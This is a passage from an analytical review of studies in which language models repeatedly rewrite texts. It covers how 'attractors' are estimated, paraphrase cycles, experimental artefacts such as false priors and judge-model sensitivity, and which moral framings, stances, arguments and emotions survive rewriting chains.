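I is the line's intercept and s its slope. If s is 0, the predicted final score is the same wherever the text began. If s is close to 1, the differences between the starting texts survive almost intact. The attractor's position is the score that the line leaves unchanged. If that score is x, then x = I + s × x, which gives

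position = I / (1 − s)

strength = 1 − s

Suppose that for positivity the intercept I is 0.45 and the slope s is 0.25. The attractor's position is then 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6, and its strength is 0.75. A chain that starts with a gloomy text scoring −0.8 would end at 0.25, and one that starts with a very cheerful text scoring 1 would end at 0.70. The method assumes the same line applies when the last text of one chain starts another, so each further chain would close three-quarters of the remaining distance to 0.6.

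| Steps | Text starting at −0.8 | Text starting at 0 | Text starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Strength describes a whole chain of 50 steps. If the researcher had fitted the line to chains of 100 steps, with the same model and drift, the slope would have been 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, and the strength about 0.94, while the position would have stayed at 0.6. Strengths are therefore comparable only between chains of equal length. To check their positions, Perez and colleagues estimated them from the first ten steps alone and compared the estimates with the texts after 50 steps. They judged by eye that the match was good.

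### What the measurements showed

The design described earlier produced 1,800 chains, or 90,000 rewrites, across six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models and two Mistral models. All six date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact positions of their attractors are a poor guide to those of current systems.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. The definition requires only that differences between texts shrink on average, so the attractors' strengths are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and almost all texts had toxicity scores close to zero within a few steps. The results for positivity depended more on the instruction. When models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, the spread of positive and negative texts stayed roughly the same, but when they took inspiration from the text or continued it,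 the attractor was more positive. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

Attraction was weakest for rephrasing, stronger for taking inspiration and strongest for continuing. An additional experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed showed the same pattern. A text's difficulty changed little after a single rewrite but dramatically over a whole chain, so here too the first step poorly predicted the final text.

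Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, made Llama3-8B's attractors stronger when the instruction was to rephrase a text or take inspiration from it. It made little difference when the instruction was to continue the text. Perez and colleagues suggest that randomness loosens the constraint imposed by a strict instruction, which leaves more room for the model's own tendencies. An open-ended instruction imposes little constraint in the first place, so raising the temperature would have less effect.

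They also compared two models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B, before and after instruction tuning. The tuned versions drifted towards shorter and more difficult texts. Tuning strengthened the pull on toxicity and weakened the pull on difficulty, but it did not clearly move the attractors for toxicity or positivity. The untuned models were already drifting towards civil text, which Perez and colleagues tentatively attributed to the choice of training data. If that holds more widely, pretraining data may explain why a chain becomes milder, and tuning may mainly speed up the change, though two models are too few to establish this.

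### What a straight line can hide

A high strength means that the starting score no longer predicts the final one, which can happen without any convergence. If a model ignored its input and chose at random, with equal odds, between writing a glowing review and a scathing one, the fitted slope would be 0 and the strength would be 1. The position would be halfway between the two, at a neutral score that no text ever had. This may partly explain why the instruction to continue scored so highly, since a continuation need not repeat anything from the text before it.

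The line can also miss strong attractors. Suppose four chains start with positivity scores of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and that negative texts always end at −0.8 and positive ones at 0.8. The slope is 0.96, so the method gives a strength of 0.04 and a position of 0. These values imply a barely detectable pull towards neutrality, but there are two strong attractors, and the starting text determines which one a chain reaches.

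Something like this happened with both Llama 3 models, whose positivity scores ended up in two separate peaks, while the other models produced one. The smaller model's attractor for positivity was significantly lower than those of most other models, but this number may average a cheerful group of texts and a gloomy one. Chains of people can split too. *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup* reports chains in which people passed on information about the traits of their own group and another group. After ten generations, a trait was typically common in both groups, common only in their own, common only in the other, or rare in both. A chain's starting point was strongly related to which of these outcomes it reached. Buskell's distinction applies here because a single equilibrium score does not show where the texts cluster. To find out, a researcher needs to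 look at the whole spread of endpoints.

### Paraphrases that go in circles

Mathematicians use "attractor" in a related but different sense, for a state or set of states, such as a loop, that a process settles into. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had several models paraphrase sentences and paragraphs for 15 rounds. They found that most chains fell into a two-step cycle, in which each version closely resembled the one from two rounds earlier.

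One of their sentences described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as a way to stop 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round, GPT-4o-mini was writing that the filibuster prevented the majority from "dominating the minority". The next version used "overpowering", and the one after that went back to "dominating". The chain had lost the vivid verb and kept alternating between these two blander ones.

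To measure this, Wang and colleagues took the average proportion of the text that changed between versions two rounds apart and subtracted it from 1. A chain that alternates perfectly between two versions scores 1. If versions two rounds apart differed as much as a text and a fresh paraphrase of it, the score would be about 0.32. For English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

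Their explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B. Once the model finds two versions to which it assigns high probability, each makes the other the obvious next step. Translating back and forth, which is also reversible, produced a similar cycle.

The cycles persisted when the researchers chose one of four prompts at random each time, alternated between four models, or raised the temperature. A prompt that demanded more variety in grammar lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round had little effect, but swapping words around had more. The design itself encouraged repetition, because the model produced ten paraphrases at each round and the researchers passed on the most probable. Choosing one at random weakened the cycles. The effect of selection also helps to explain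 why Geng and colleagues saw new sentences for much longer when word choice was random. They looked for exact repeats, so a sentence could count as new even if it closely resembled the one two steps earlier.

Newer models do something similar with computer code. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) gave a model, usually Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a short program that steers an agent around a grid and asked it to change the program. They repeated this 300 times and accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87% of chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure the chain had already visited. In control chains, an older method replaced a random part of the program with random new code, and these chains did not converge to a comparable degree. The loops therefore come from the way the model makes changes, not from repeated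 change alone.

These cycles are good evidence that a chain can settle, but weaker evidence for attractors in Sperber's sense, which draw in texts from many different starting points. A sentence about the filibuster ends up alternating between two sentences about the filibuster, and a sentence about football would end up in a different loop. To find an attractor that the two share, a researcher would have to compare something other than wording, such as tone.

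### Surface scores and moral content

The scores that Perez and colleagues used measure tone but reveal little about moral framing. Their toxicity classifier detects rude or disrespectful language, but a text can condemn something as a grave wrong in polite language. If a chain started with "The mill is poisoning our children", from the earlier example, and its toxicity score fell to zero, the final text might no longer condemn the mill, or it might still condemn it politely.

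Positivity has a similar problem. A plea to close the mill because it harms children could easily get the same score as a plea to keep it open because closure would harm families. An appeal to harm could also become an appeal to fairness without much change in any of the four scores. The strong attractor near zero toxicity is good evidence that rewritten texts become more civil, but these measurements do not show whether the texts also contain less moral framing or a different kind.

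A researcher could apply the same regression to a score for how strongly a text condemns something, but not to kinds of framing, because harm, fairness and purity are not points on a single scale. A table like the one Claidière and colleagues made for the two pronunciations of "data" would suit kinds of framing better. It would record how often each framing turns into each of the others at a single step.

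## The view that chains reveal their own set-up

The experimenter chooses a chain's instruction, the rule for passing material on and the tool that scores the result. Any of these can make chains converge, whatever the model's own leanings. Sceptics argue that some endpoints that look like priors or attractors come from these choices, and in one case they can prove that this is possible.

### How a chain can produce a false prior

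When Zhu and Griffiths used chains to recover GPT-4's expectations about coins, the chains drifted towards nearly all heads or nearly all tails. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model with no expectations about coins would produce the same pattern.

In their version of the task, the prompt gives the number of heads in ten tosses and asks the model to predict the number in 100 more. A program divides the prediction by 100 to get a probability, simulates ten tosses at that probability and puts the result into the next prompt. Suppose the model simply scales up what it reads, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes a prediction of 70. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed tosses most probable, and it involves no prior. The chain then follows this rule:

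heads(i+1) ~ Binomial(10, heads(i) / 10)

The next count is the number of heads in ten tosses of a coin whose chance of landing heads is the current proportion of heads. After 7 heads, the program might draw 6 or 8, and the model's next prediction changes accordingly. After 9 heads, the program draws ten heads about 35% of the time. The model then predicts 100 heads out of 100, so the program simulates a coin that always lands heads, and the count stays at ten. A count of zero also stays fixed, for the same reason, and every chain eventually reaches one of these two counts.

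The rule also gives the share of chains in each trap. On average, ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time produce three heads, so the average count over many chains never changes. If all the chains start at 3, the average is still 3 when every chain has reached either 0 or 10. That is possible only if 30% of them are at 10:

final share at all heads = starting heads / 10

The polarisation comes from random sampling that the next step treats as fact, not from any prior about coins. A researcher who took this endpoint for a prior would wrongly conclude that the model expects coins always to land the same way. The experimenter also controls how quickly the chains polarise. With 1,000 simulated tosses per step, they would need about a hundred times as many steps to reach the extremes, so a short experiment would show almost no polarisation in the same model.

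### Varying the starting point

Cui and Yu propose running the chain from several starting values and comparing the endpoints. Learners who sample from a posterior all reach the prior, so their endpoints should match. If the endpoints depend on the starting value, the model isn't sampling the way Griffiths and Kalish's proof requires.

They tried this on six models, all now several generations old. On the coin task, GPT-4o-mini failed, and its endpoints followed the starting count along the line the formula predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B each ended with the same distribution whatever the starting count, and none had peaks at both extremes. The two Claude models clustered around an even coin, and Llama leaned towards tails.

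All six models passed the lifespan task, in which the model predicts how long a man of a given age will live. A model that only followed the data would have failed badly. A man who lives to 80 could be met at any age up to 80, so the chance of meeting him at exactly 40 is lower than if he died at 40. The maximum likelihood prediction is therefore that he is about to die. The program would next pick an age no higher than the predicted lifespan, and the chain would move towards men who die at the age of one. GPT-4o-mini passed here but failed on coins, so whether a model behaves like a sampler seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

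Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4, so they have not shown that their alternative explanation of its coin result is right. Their test is also better at detecting false priors than at confirming real ones. GPT-4o's coin chains ended at all heads from every start, as they would if the model had a firm belief. Cui and Yu instead attribute this to a model that mostly follows the data while avoiding predictions of zero heads, so that chains can leave all tails but not all heads. The maximising learners in the earlier moral example would also pass the test, because their chains settle at 67% "wrong" from any start, although their prior is 20%.

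Rewriting chains can contain similar traps. Suppose a model shortens an article about the paper mill and happens to drop the one sentence that condemns it, and later steps are unlikely to restore that sentence. Chains would then collect at a neutral framing even if the model were no more likely to drop a condemnation than any other sentence. Starting chains from different framings would not expose this trap, because chains that began neutral would stay neutral. A better check would compare how quickly condemnations and other sentences of similar length disappear.

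### Changing the instruction

Geng and colleagues define a chain by its model, its prompt and the decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words. Changing any of these creates a different chain, which may end somewhere else. Each attractor that Perez and colleagues measured is therefore a property of a model combined with an instruction.

The wording of the instruction matters in the library story, which shrank to about 50 words. Ghafouri and Ferrara told the model to share the important parts, which implies leaving things out, and many human editors would also cut a councilman's doubts before the name of the city. The model may have dropped the hedges because it was following the instruction. Ghafouri and Ferrara used only one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and one relay instruction. They accept that other models and prompts might give different results, though they expect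 compression and convergence to be general.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of social simulations built from language models, reran a telephone-game study with three different prompts. The original prompt told the model to pass the message on "as accurately as possible", a neutral one only asked it to relay the message, and a third asked it to be "as inaccurate as possible". Each condition had 100 chains of 15 steps, with five chains starting from each of 20 texts. The team used GPT-3.5 for the chains and a standard measure of sentence similarity to track how well the texts kept their meaning.

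Meaning decayed faster under the neutral prompt than under the accurate one (coefficient 0.011, P < 0.0001). The team found no significant difference between the neutral chains and the deliberately inaccurate ones (0.044, P = 0.079), and concluded that the high fidelity in the original study came from its prompt.

The first comparison is good evidence that an accuracy instruction slows decay. The second is weaker than it looks. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about −0.005 to 0.093, so the data are compatible with no difference or a substantial one. The experiment also measured only how far the texts moved, so it doesn't show whether accurate and neutral chains were heading towards the same kind of text at different speeds.

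The team also audited 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. They showed the studies' instructions to six recent models, which identified the purpose of the experiment in 65% of cases, and in about 73% of cases for studies of how information and misinformation spread. A model that recognises a telephone game may produce the distortions it has read about. The six models also judged that about half of the prompts steered the agents towards the reported result, though they agreed only moderately with human reviewers on this. In one study, the prompt had told the agents to show confirmation bias. When the team deleted that passage, the share of agents who believed a false story at the end fell from 56% to 33%.

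Instructions can also shift the level at which drift settles. In *Drift No More?* (2025), which covers rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations, models drifted from their original goal and then levelled off. Reminding them of the goal partway through reduced the drift. This makes it hard to treat the level where drift settles as a fixed feature of the model.

### When the scoring changes

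Researchers often use a language model to judge the moral content of a chain's texts, and the judge has its own sensitivities. To measure such sensitivities, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They made altered versions of each post without changing the conflict. Four models then assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict.

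Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the range of 4% to 13% that changed when the models judged the same post twice. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%. Retelling the story in the third person had the largest effect, altering 27.3%. These versions also removed the forum's own vocabulary, so the effect may not be due to perspective alone.

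The format of the question also affected the verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on the unaltered posts, and moving the same instructions to the system message, a separate part of the prompt, changed 22.5%. When the models received only the post, with no request for a judgement, a program inferred the verdict from their advice, and 55% of verdicts changed. The share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Models that reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts, at an overall rate of 19.4% across the different versions of the task.

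Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format of the question affects verdicts more than the wording of the story does. The comparison is uneven because their format tests contained a larger share of difficult cases. For those tests they chose equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. Even so, changing the format altered more than a fifth of the verdicts without adding any information about the conflict.

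This is a serious problem for measuring moral drift, because rewriting often changes the point of view. A chain might turn a first-person confession into a third-person summary and keep every relevant fact, yet a model scoring blame could still reach a different verdict in about a quarter of cases. These changes would not average out, because in the Reddit experiment, changes in point of view tended to move verdicts from one person's fault towards everyone's or no one's. A researcher could therefore report that the chain had softened a condemnation when much of the softening came from the scoring. One safeguard is to put the original text into the third person by hand, score that version as well, and use it as the baseline.

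### Drift that happens at the start

An experiment that compares only the first text with the last can't show when a change happened. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) separated early changes from later ones in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*. They built about 1,200 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. The personas then held about 4,000 conversations in pairs on 15 topics, such as unemployment benefits and remote work, and each carried a summary of its past discussions into the next.

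A judge model checked whether each persona expressed its assigned values in its first two conversations, and whether its values over the whole history differed from those it showed at the start. Under the strict standard, the persona had to lean clearly toward its assigned side. The lenient standard also accepted a balanced position.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start (strict) | Same, lenient | Drifted later (strict) | Same, lenient |
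|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

More than half of the personas failed at the outset under the strict standard, and only about 2% to 6% drifted afterwards. The overall distribution of values still changed a great deal. The share of personas that were both traditional and survival-oriented rose from 10.3% as assigned to 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma by the end. Someone comparing only the assigned and final values would think the society had drifted towards survival values, although most of the gap was probably there from the first conversations.

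The method does not fully support such a sharp contrast. The first two conversations contained about 19 turns on average, and a change during those turns would count as a failure to start correctly. The later measure compares these conversations with a history of about six that includes them, which makes later drift look smaller. The judge's reliability is also uncertain. On 40 conversations, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while another judge model scored 0.10. Many of the topics also concern income and job security, which may explain some of the movement towards survival values.

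Other parts of the prompt also affected the starting values. Personas told to argue persuasively had three to five times the odds of missing their assigned values, compared with the study's reference style. When Atif and colleagues removed age, religion, occupation and other personal details, strict success at the start rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. They ran this version on 82 personas spread evenly over all the combinations of values. Part of the improvement may come from this different mix, because personas with moderate values were the hardest to reproduce and were more common in the full sample.

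These were conversations, which differ from chains in the ways described earlier, and they started from a description of a person. In a rewriting chain, the researcher has the first text and knows what it contains. The equivalent risk is that the first rewrite changes the text differently from the later ones, perhaps because it starts from a person's writing and they start from the model's own.

Early change alone does not establish this. In the first worked example, the share of condemning texts fell by 10 percentage points at the first step, 8.8 at the second and 7.7 at the third, although the same rule applied each time. A repeated rule produces its largest change first because the texts are then furthest from where they will settle. If the first step were special, its drop would be much larger than expected from the later ones, for example 40 points followed by 3 and then 2.6.

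Real chains seem to contain both quick and slow changes. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library story, half the hedges disappeared within one step. In another of their experiments, a text that set out three perspectives on data privacy gradually turned into an analytical summary, and the share of words such as "framework" and "pillars" was still rising late in the 100-step chains. A one-step test would detect the loss of hedges but miss most of the change in how the text presents disagreement.

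### The reply

The set-up is a poor explanation for a leaning that appears under many instructions and from many starting points. Perez and colleagues' texts became less toxic whether the model rephrased them, took inspiration from them or continued them. Geng and colleagues found that switching between two rephrasing prompts changed the number of distinct sentences in a chain much less than switching between random and fixed word choice. But both prompts asked for a paraphrase, and a count of sentences doesn't measure moral content.

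Ghafouri and Ferrara ran a stronger test of starting points. They wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and started chains from each. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the gap between the most and least assertive versions shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6, with all ten settling around 4.4. The confident versions still ended slightly higher, at about 4.5, than the hedged ones, at about 4.3. The chains made tentative texts more confident and overconfident ones less so, which is hard to explain by a trap that only removes words. All of these chains used the same model and instruction, so the instruction may still have set the level at which they met.

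Atif and colleagues' results are more robust to changes in the prompt. The most common shift, from traditional and balanced to traditional and survival-oriented, appeared in all three models and persisted when they removed the personal details. But the three models shared the same judge and topics, so their agreement doesn't rule out the possibility that the judge or the topics influenced the results.

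A sceptic who shows that instructions change a model's endpoint has not yet shown that they change its ranking against other models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of model A's texts still condemn the mill at the end of a chain when the instruction is to rephrase, and 20% when it is to summarise. For model B the figures are 40% and 5%. Neither model has a single endpoint, but A keeps more condemnation than B under both instructions, and that difference is a property of the models. If B kept more than A when summarising, there would be no general ranking to report.

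The other part of the reply is that real uses come with instructions too. A newsroom that uses a model to condense reports must tell it to do so, and if that instruction removes condemnation, readers lose it whether or not the model had a leaning against it. *The PIMMUR Principles* concedes part of this, since its criteria apply to claims about human society and exempt studies that examine only how a group of machines behaves. The charge that a result is an artefact is therefore much stronger against someone who uses GPT-3.5 chains to study rumours among people than against someone who wants to know what a chain of GPT-3.5 rewrites does to a news story.

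This defence narrows what the results can show. If the instruction is part of what the researcher is studying, a finding made with "Share the important parts" applies to systems that use similar wording. Even a small change may matter. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, one final request to write for a human reader changed the emotion of some texts more than the previous hundred steps had. An editor who wants to know how her own system will affect moral language would learn most from chains that use her own prompts and texts.

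## Which moral framings and stances survive repeated rewriting

Besides a text's stance and moral framing, rewriting can change how the text presents disagreement. Suppose an article reports that parents near a paper mill want it closed because their children are ill, while workers there fear losing their homes. A rewrite might say that the town needs to balance public health against employment. Neither version takes a side and both refer to harm, but the rewrite no longer shows that the parents and workers disagree.

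Ghafouri and Ferrara found large changes in framing and in how disagreement was presented, but little change in stance, which they measured only indirectly. Their study provides the fullest evidence on all three.

Their study has five parts, covering news, scientific certainty, contested questions, political arguments and emotion. Each part used the set-up described earlier, with 100 chains of 100 steps and Gemini 3 Flash as the model. An extra step then told the model to share the result with a human reader. For each part, about 200 people recruited online read either the original or a version from that extra step. Everyone who read a rewritten version of a given text saw the same one, so the results about readers depend on which of the 100 chains it came from.

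### How certain a text sounds

The ten sweetener passages started between 2.4 and 7.2 on the assertiveness scale and converged near 4.4. The three most assertive lost 2.27 points on average, while the two most hedged gained 1.70. Ghafouri and Ferrara infer from this difference an implicit norm against overclaiming. But the assertive passages also started further from 4.4, so a chain that pulled equally hard toward 4.4 from both directions would produce the same asymmetry.

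The versions that readers saw differ in ways the scale misses. One original called it an "irrefutable fact" that sweeteners bring about weight loss. After the chain, it stated only that people use them to help reduce calories and manage their weight. Another original was hedged and suggested that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". After the chain, it cited "recent research" and explained that people typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. The two texts had become similar in tone but still disagreed about the evidence.

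Readers nevertheless found both rewritten versions more credible than the originals. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. Readers also thought both rewrites expressed a more appropriate level of confidence. The originals were close to caricatures, which made it easy for a plainer version to seem more credible, but readers rated the rewrite of the hedged text higher even though it contained an invented research finding.

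Moral condemnation is often expressed with great certainty, so a chain that pulls texts towards moderate confidence might turn "this is wrong" into "this raises concerns". This is an extrapolation, because none of the ten passages made a moral claim.

### Who disagrees with whom

For contested questions, Ghafouri and Ferrara used a passage on how organisations should manage personal data. It set out three views, one stressing the benefits of wide access to data, one the risks of misuse, and one the effect on public trust. The views were introduced with phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes", and the passage ended with a statement that each approach involves trade-offs.

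After 100 steps, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives. The share of texts that explicitly acknowledged trade-offs fell from 100% to 59%, and balancing language such as "however" and "on the other hand" fell by 63%. The texts also gained an average of 1.13 numbered or bulleted lists, although the original had none and the instruction didn't ask for any.

The figure of 0.91 probably exaggerates the loss of ideas, because a perspective counted as present only if the text contained at least two of its keywords. The version that readers saw is a numbered list of three trade-offs, such as "Utility vs. Security", and it mentions service quality, data misuse and trust. It keeps something of each original view but no longer mentions the people who held them.

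A model acting as judge rated each text from 1, for presenting viewpoints people hold, to 5, for offering an analytical framework. The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. The final scores had a standard deviation of 1.88, close to the maximum of about 1.98 for a five-point scale with that average. Most texts must therefore have scored near one end or the other, with a little over half turning into frameworks and the rest still presenting viewpoints.

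The same arithmetic applies to advocacy, which the judge rated from 1 for balanced or descriptive language to 5 for explicitly prescriptive language. The average stayed low, rising from 1.04 to 1.88, and Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains changed how the texts presented the issue without favouring a position. But with a standard deviation of 1.46 around the 1.88 average, at least a seventh of the texts must have scored above the midpoint. The scale did not record which side a text favoured, so those texts may have told organisations to strike a balance rather than to share more or less data.

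In the news story about library renovations, losing the speaker changed the message. In the original, a councilman who had voted against the project argued that the timetable was unrealistic and pointed to a parks project that had gone 40% over budget. In the rewritten version that readers saw, his argument became the article's own assessment that the library project "faces significant risks", including a high probability of delays and overruns of up to 40%. Only 1% of these readers could identify who had raised the objection, but their support for the project did not differ significantly from that of people who read the original.

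Readers of the data passage, where rewriting had replaced a debate with a framework, noticed the change more. They agreed less that the rewritten text presented multiple perspectives fairly (4.85 against 5.90 on a seven-point scale), that they understood the issue well (3.39 against 4.71) and, by a smaller margin, that organisations are irresponsible if they fail to balance access and privacy (5.42 against 5.92). But they were no more likely to think the issue had a single correct answer, and about as likely as other readers to regard both sides as reasonable.

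### Which arguments last

The part on political arguments used two issues: whether to allow apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes, and whether a university should host a controversial speaker. For each issue, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote four arguments of similar length, one strong and one weak on each side. They took this distinction from the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, for whom a strong argument appeals to something that readily occurs to people and seems relevant to them.

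| Issue | Strong, in favour | Weak, in favour | Strong, against | Weak, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Affordability | Environment | Neighbourhood character | Local democratic control |
| Campus speaker | Free expression | Educational value | Physical safety | University's reputation |

The models rewrote all four arguments together in a single text in one condition and each argument separately in the other. A program scored survival as the share of eight listed phrases, such as "housing costs" or "working families", that still appeared in the text.

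When the arguments passed through the chain together, strong ones ended with a score of 0.25 and weak ones with 0.14. Arguments for and against survived about equally, at 0.19 and 0.20. When each argument passed through alone, the advantage of strong arguments was small for housing and disappeared for the campus speaker. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chain filters arguments by quality rather than ideology, and that competition harms weak ones most.

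A simpler explanation is the scoring method. The phrase list for physical safety includes both "physical safety" and "safety", and the list for free expression includes both "free expression" and "expression". Naming either of these strong arguments therefore matches two phrases out of eight, for a score of 0.25, while naming educational value or institutional reputation matches one, for a score of 0.125. In the version that readers saw, the debate had shrunk to two sentences that name the four considerations and advise balancing them. That text treats all four identically, but the strong arguments still score 0.125 higher, close to the average advantage of 0.133 across the 100 chains on this issue.

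This would also explain why the advantage appeared mainly when the arguments shared a text. A chain that has to fit four arguments into a short message may reduce each to its name, and the names of the strong arguments contain more of the listed phrases. It could also partly explain why the two sides survived equally, since a message that names every argument favours neither side.

The claim about competition has a separate weakness. Weak arguments lost 15 percentage points when they shared a text and strong ones lost 3, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The comparison uses only eight arguments, and running more chains would not change that. The evidence for the arguments' strength is also indirect, because Chong and Druckman tested people's responses to similar arguments on related issues, while only a language model rated the persuasiveness of these texts.

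The loss of balance is clearer. People who read the original campus text rated it 6.46 out of 7 for presenting both sides fairly, while those who read the two-sentence version rated it 4.46. Support for hosting the speaker barely differed, but readers of the short version were less confident in their opinions and attached more importance to physical safety (4.43 against 4.00 on a five-point scale). Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that the chain may have preserved or amplified arguments about risk, but the short version gave each consideration exactly two words.

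### Whether the position itself survives

Arguments on both sides survived equally, but this does not show that stance survives. The campus and housing texts with all four arguments were balanced from the start, as was the passage on data, so they had no stance to lose. The arguments that were rewritten on their own did take sides. The one about affordability, for example, ended by recommending more types of housing. These would have been a good test of whether stance survives, but the program checked only for listed phrases, and a text could keep "housing costs" and "supply" while dropping the recommendation.

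Studies of single rewrites give more reason for concern. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Essays that took no side were 68.9% more common among people who let the model write much of their essay than among people who had no model. However, participants chose how much to rely on the model, so those without strong opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them.

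A second experiment avoided this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three models revise them using comments from a human expert. The revisions tended to be more supportive of the technology, and some changed the conclusion even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, although its version still concluded that America was not ready. These examples show that such reversals happen, but not how often.

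The direction of change also varies between studies. Essays about happiness moved towards neutrality and those about cars towards approval, while in the one-step test of debate arguments described earlier, GPT-5.4 mostly turned mild agreement into strong agreement. A chain could therefore shift stance differently depending on the topic and the task. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) comes closest to tracking a verdict through a chain. Three models in turn judged whether Taiwanese officials should be recalled, and inherited stances moved back towards each model's own reading of the evidence rather than towards neutrality.

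### Anger, disgust and hope

The chains on emotion come closest to testing moral condemnation. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five social media posts, each expressing a different emotion, by someone who is leaving a company after five years for a new job in Seattle. The angry writer has been betrayed and forced out, and hopes the place burns to the ground. The disgusted writer describes a corrupt "cesspool" full of vile people and wants to wash off the contamination. A judge model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, then chose the main emotion in each version from the same five.

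| Emotion in the original | Still the main emotion after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After the version for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

Anger survived in nearly every chain, but disgust almost disappeared, and most of that loss came within ten steps. By step 100, the judge classified 61% of the originally disgusted posts as hopeful and 33% as anxious.

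Ghafouri and Ferrara attribute this to how complex the emotions are. They treat anger, anxiety and joy as basic, and disgust and hope as more complex emotions that involve moral evaluation or thoughts about the future. But psychologists often count disgust as basic, as does the standard word list that Abdulhai and colleagues used to measure emotion. Anger at a betrayal also involves a moral evaluation. The angry writer and the disgusted writer both condemn the employer, but only one of those condemnations disappeared.

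The plots of the two posts may matter more. The angry post's grievance is an event: the company forced the writer out, and the writer has to move as a result. A summary that keeps the main facts therefore keeps the reason for the anger. The disgusted post expresses its condemnation mostly through adjectives and images. Without them, it is a fairly hopeful story about someone leaving a bad workplace for a new job. With only one post per emotion, the experiment can't separate the effect of the emotion from that of the plot. A better test would use two posts about the same events, with one writer angry and the other disgusted at having been forced out.

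The transformation also looks larger than it is because the judge had to choose one of five emotions, with no option for neutral, relieved or mixed. It would have to assign an emotion even to a dry report that someone is leaving a corrupt company for a new city, and hope is the most likely choice. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) describes a related problem in tests of moral views, where model judges fail to separate abstentions from positions.

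When the judge rated every emotion in a text from 0 to 5, the originally disgusted posts averaged 2.95 for hope and 2.49 for anxiety at step 100, which is much less cheerful than the label suggests. Their average disgust rating had clearly fallen, from 5.0 to 1.57. On a separate seven-point scale from very negative to very positive, these posts began at 1.01. For step 100, the paper gives 4.09 (almost exactly neutral) in one place and 4.93 (slightly positive) in another. It also gives two figures for the anxious posts, 2.05 and 2.55.

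#### Reporting an emotion and expressing it

Another experiment varied the strength of emotion rather than its type, using five versions of a job announcement ranging from flat to ecstatic. The judge rated emotional intensity from 1 to 7.

| Original post | Intensity at the start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Mild | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| Strong | 5.05 | 1.50 |
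| Ecstatic | 6.75 | 3.65 |

All five lost intensity, and the strong post ended up below the mild one. The judge was not very consistent. In an earlier check, it rated the unaltered strong post 4.10 on average, rather than 5.05. That variation is far too small to explain drops of three points, but it could explain the medium post's drop of 0.85.

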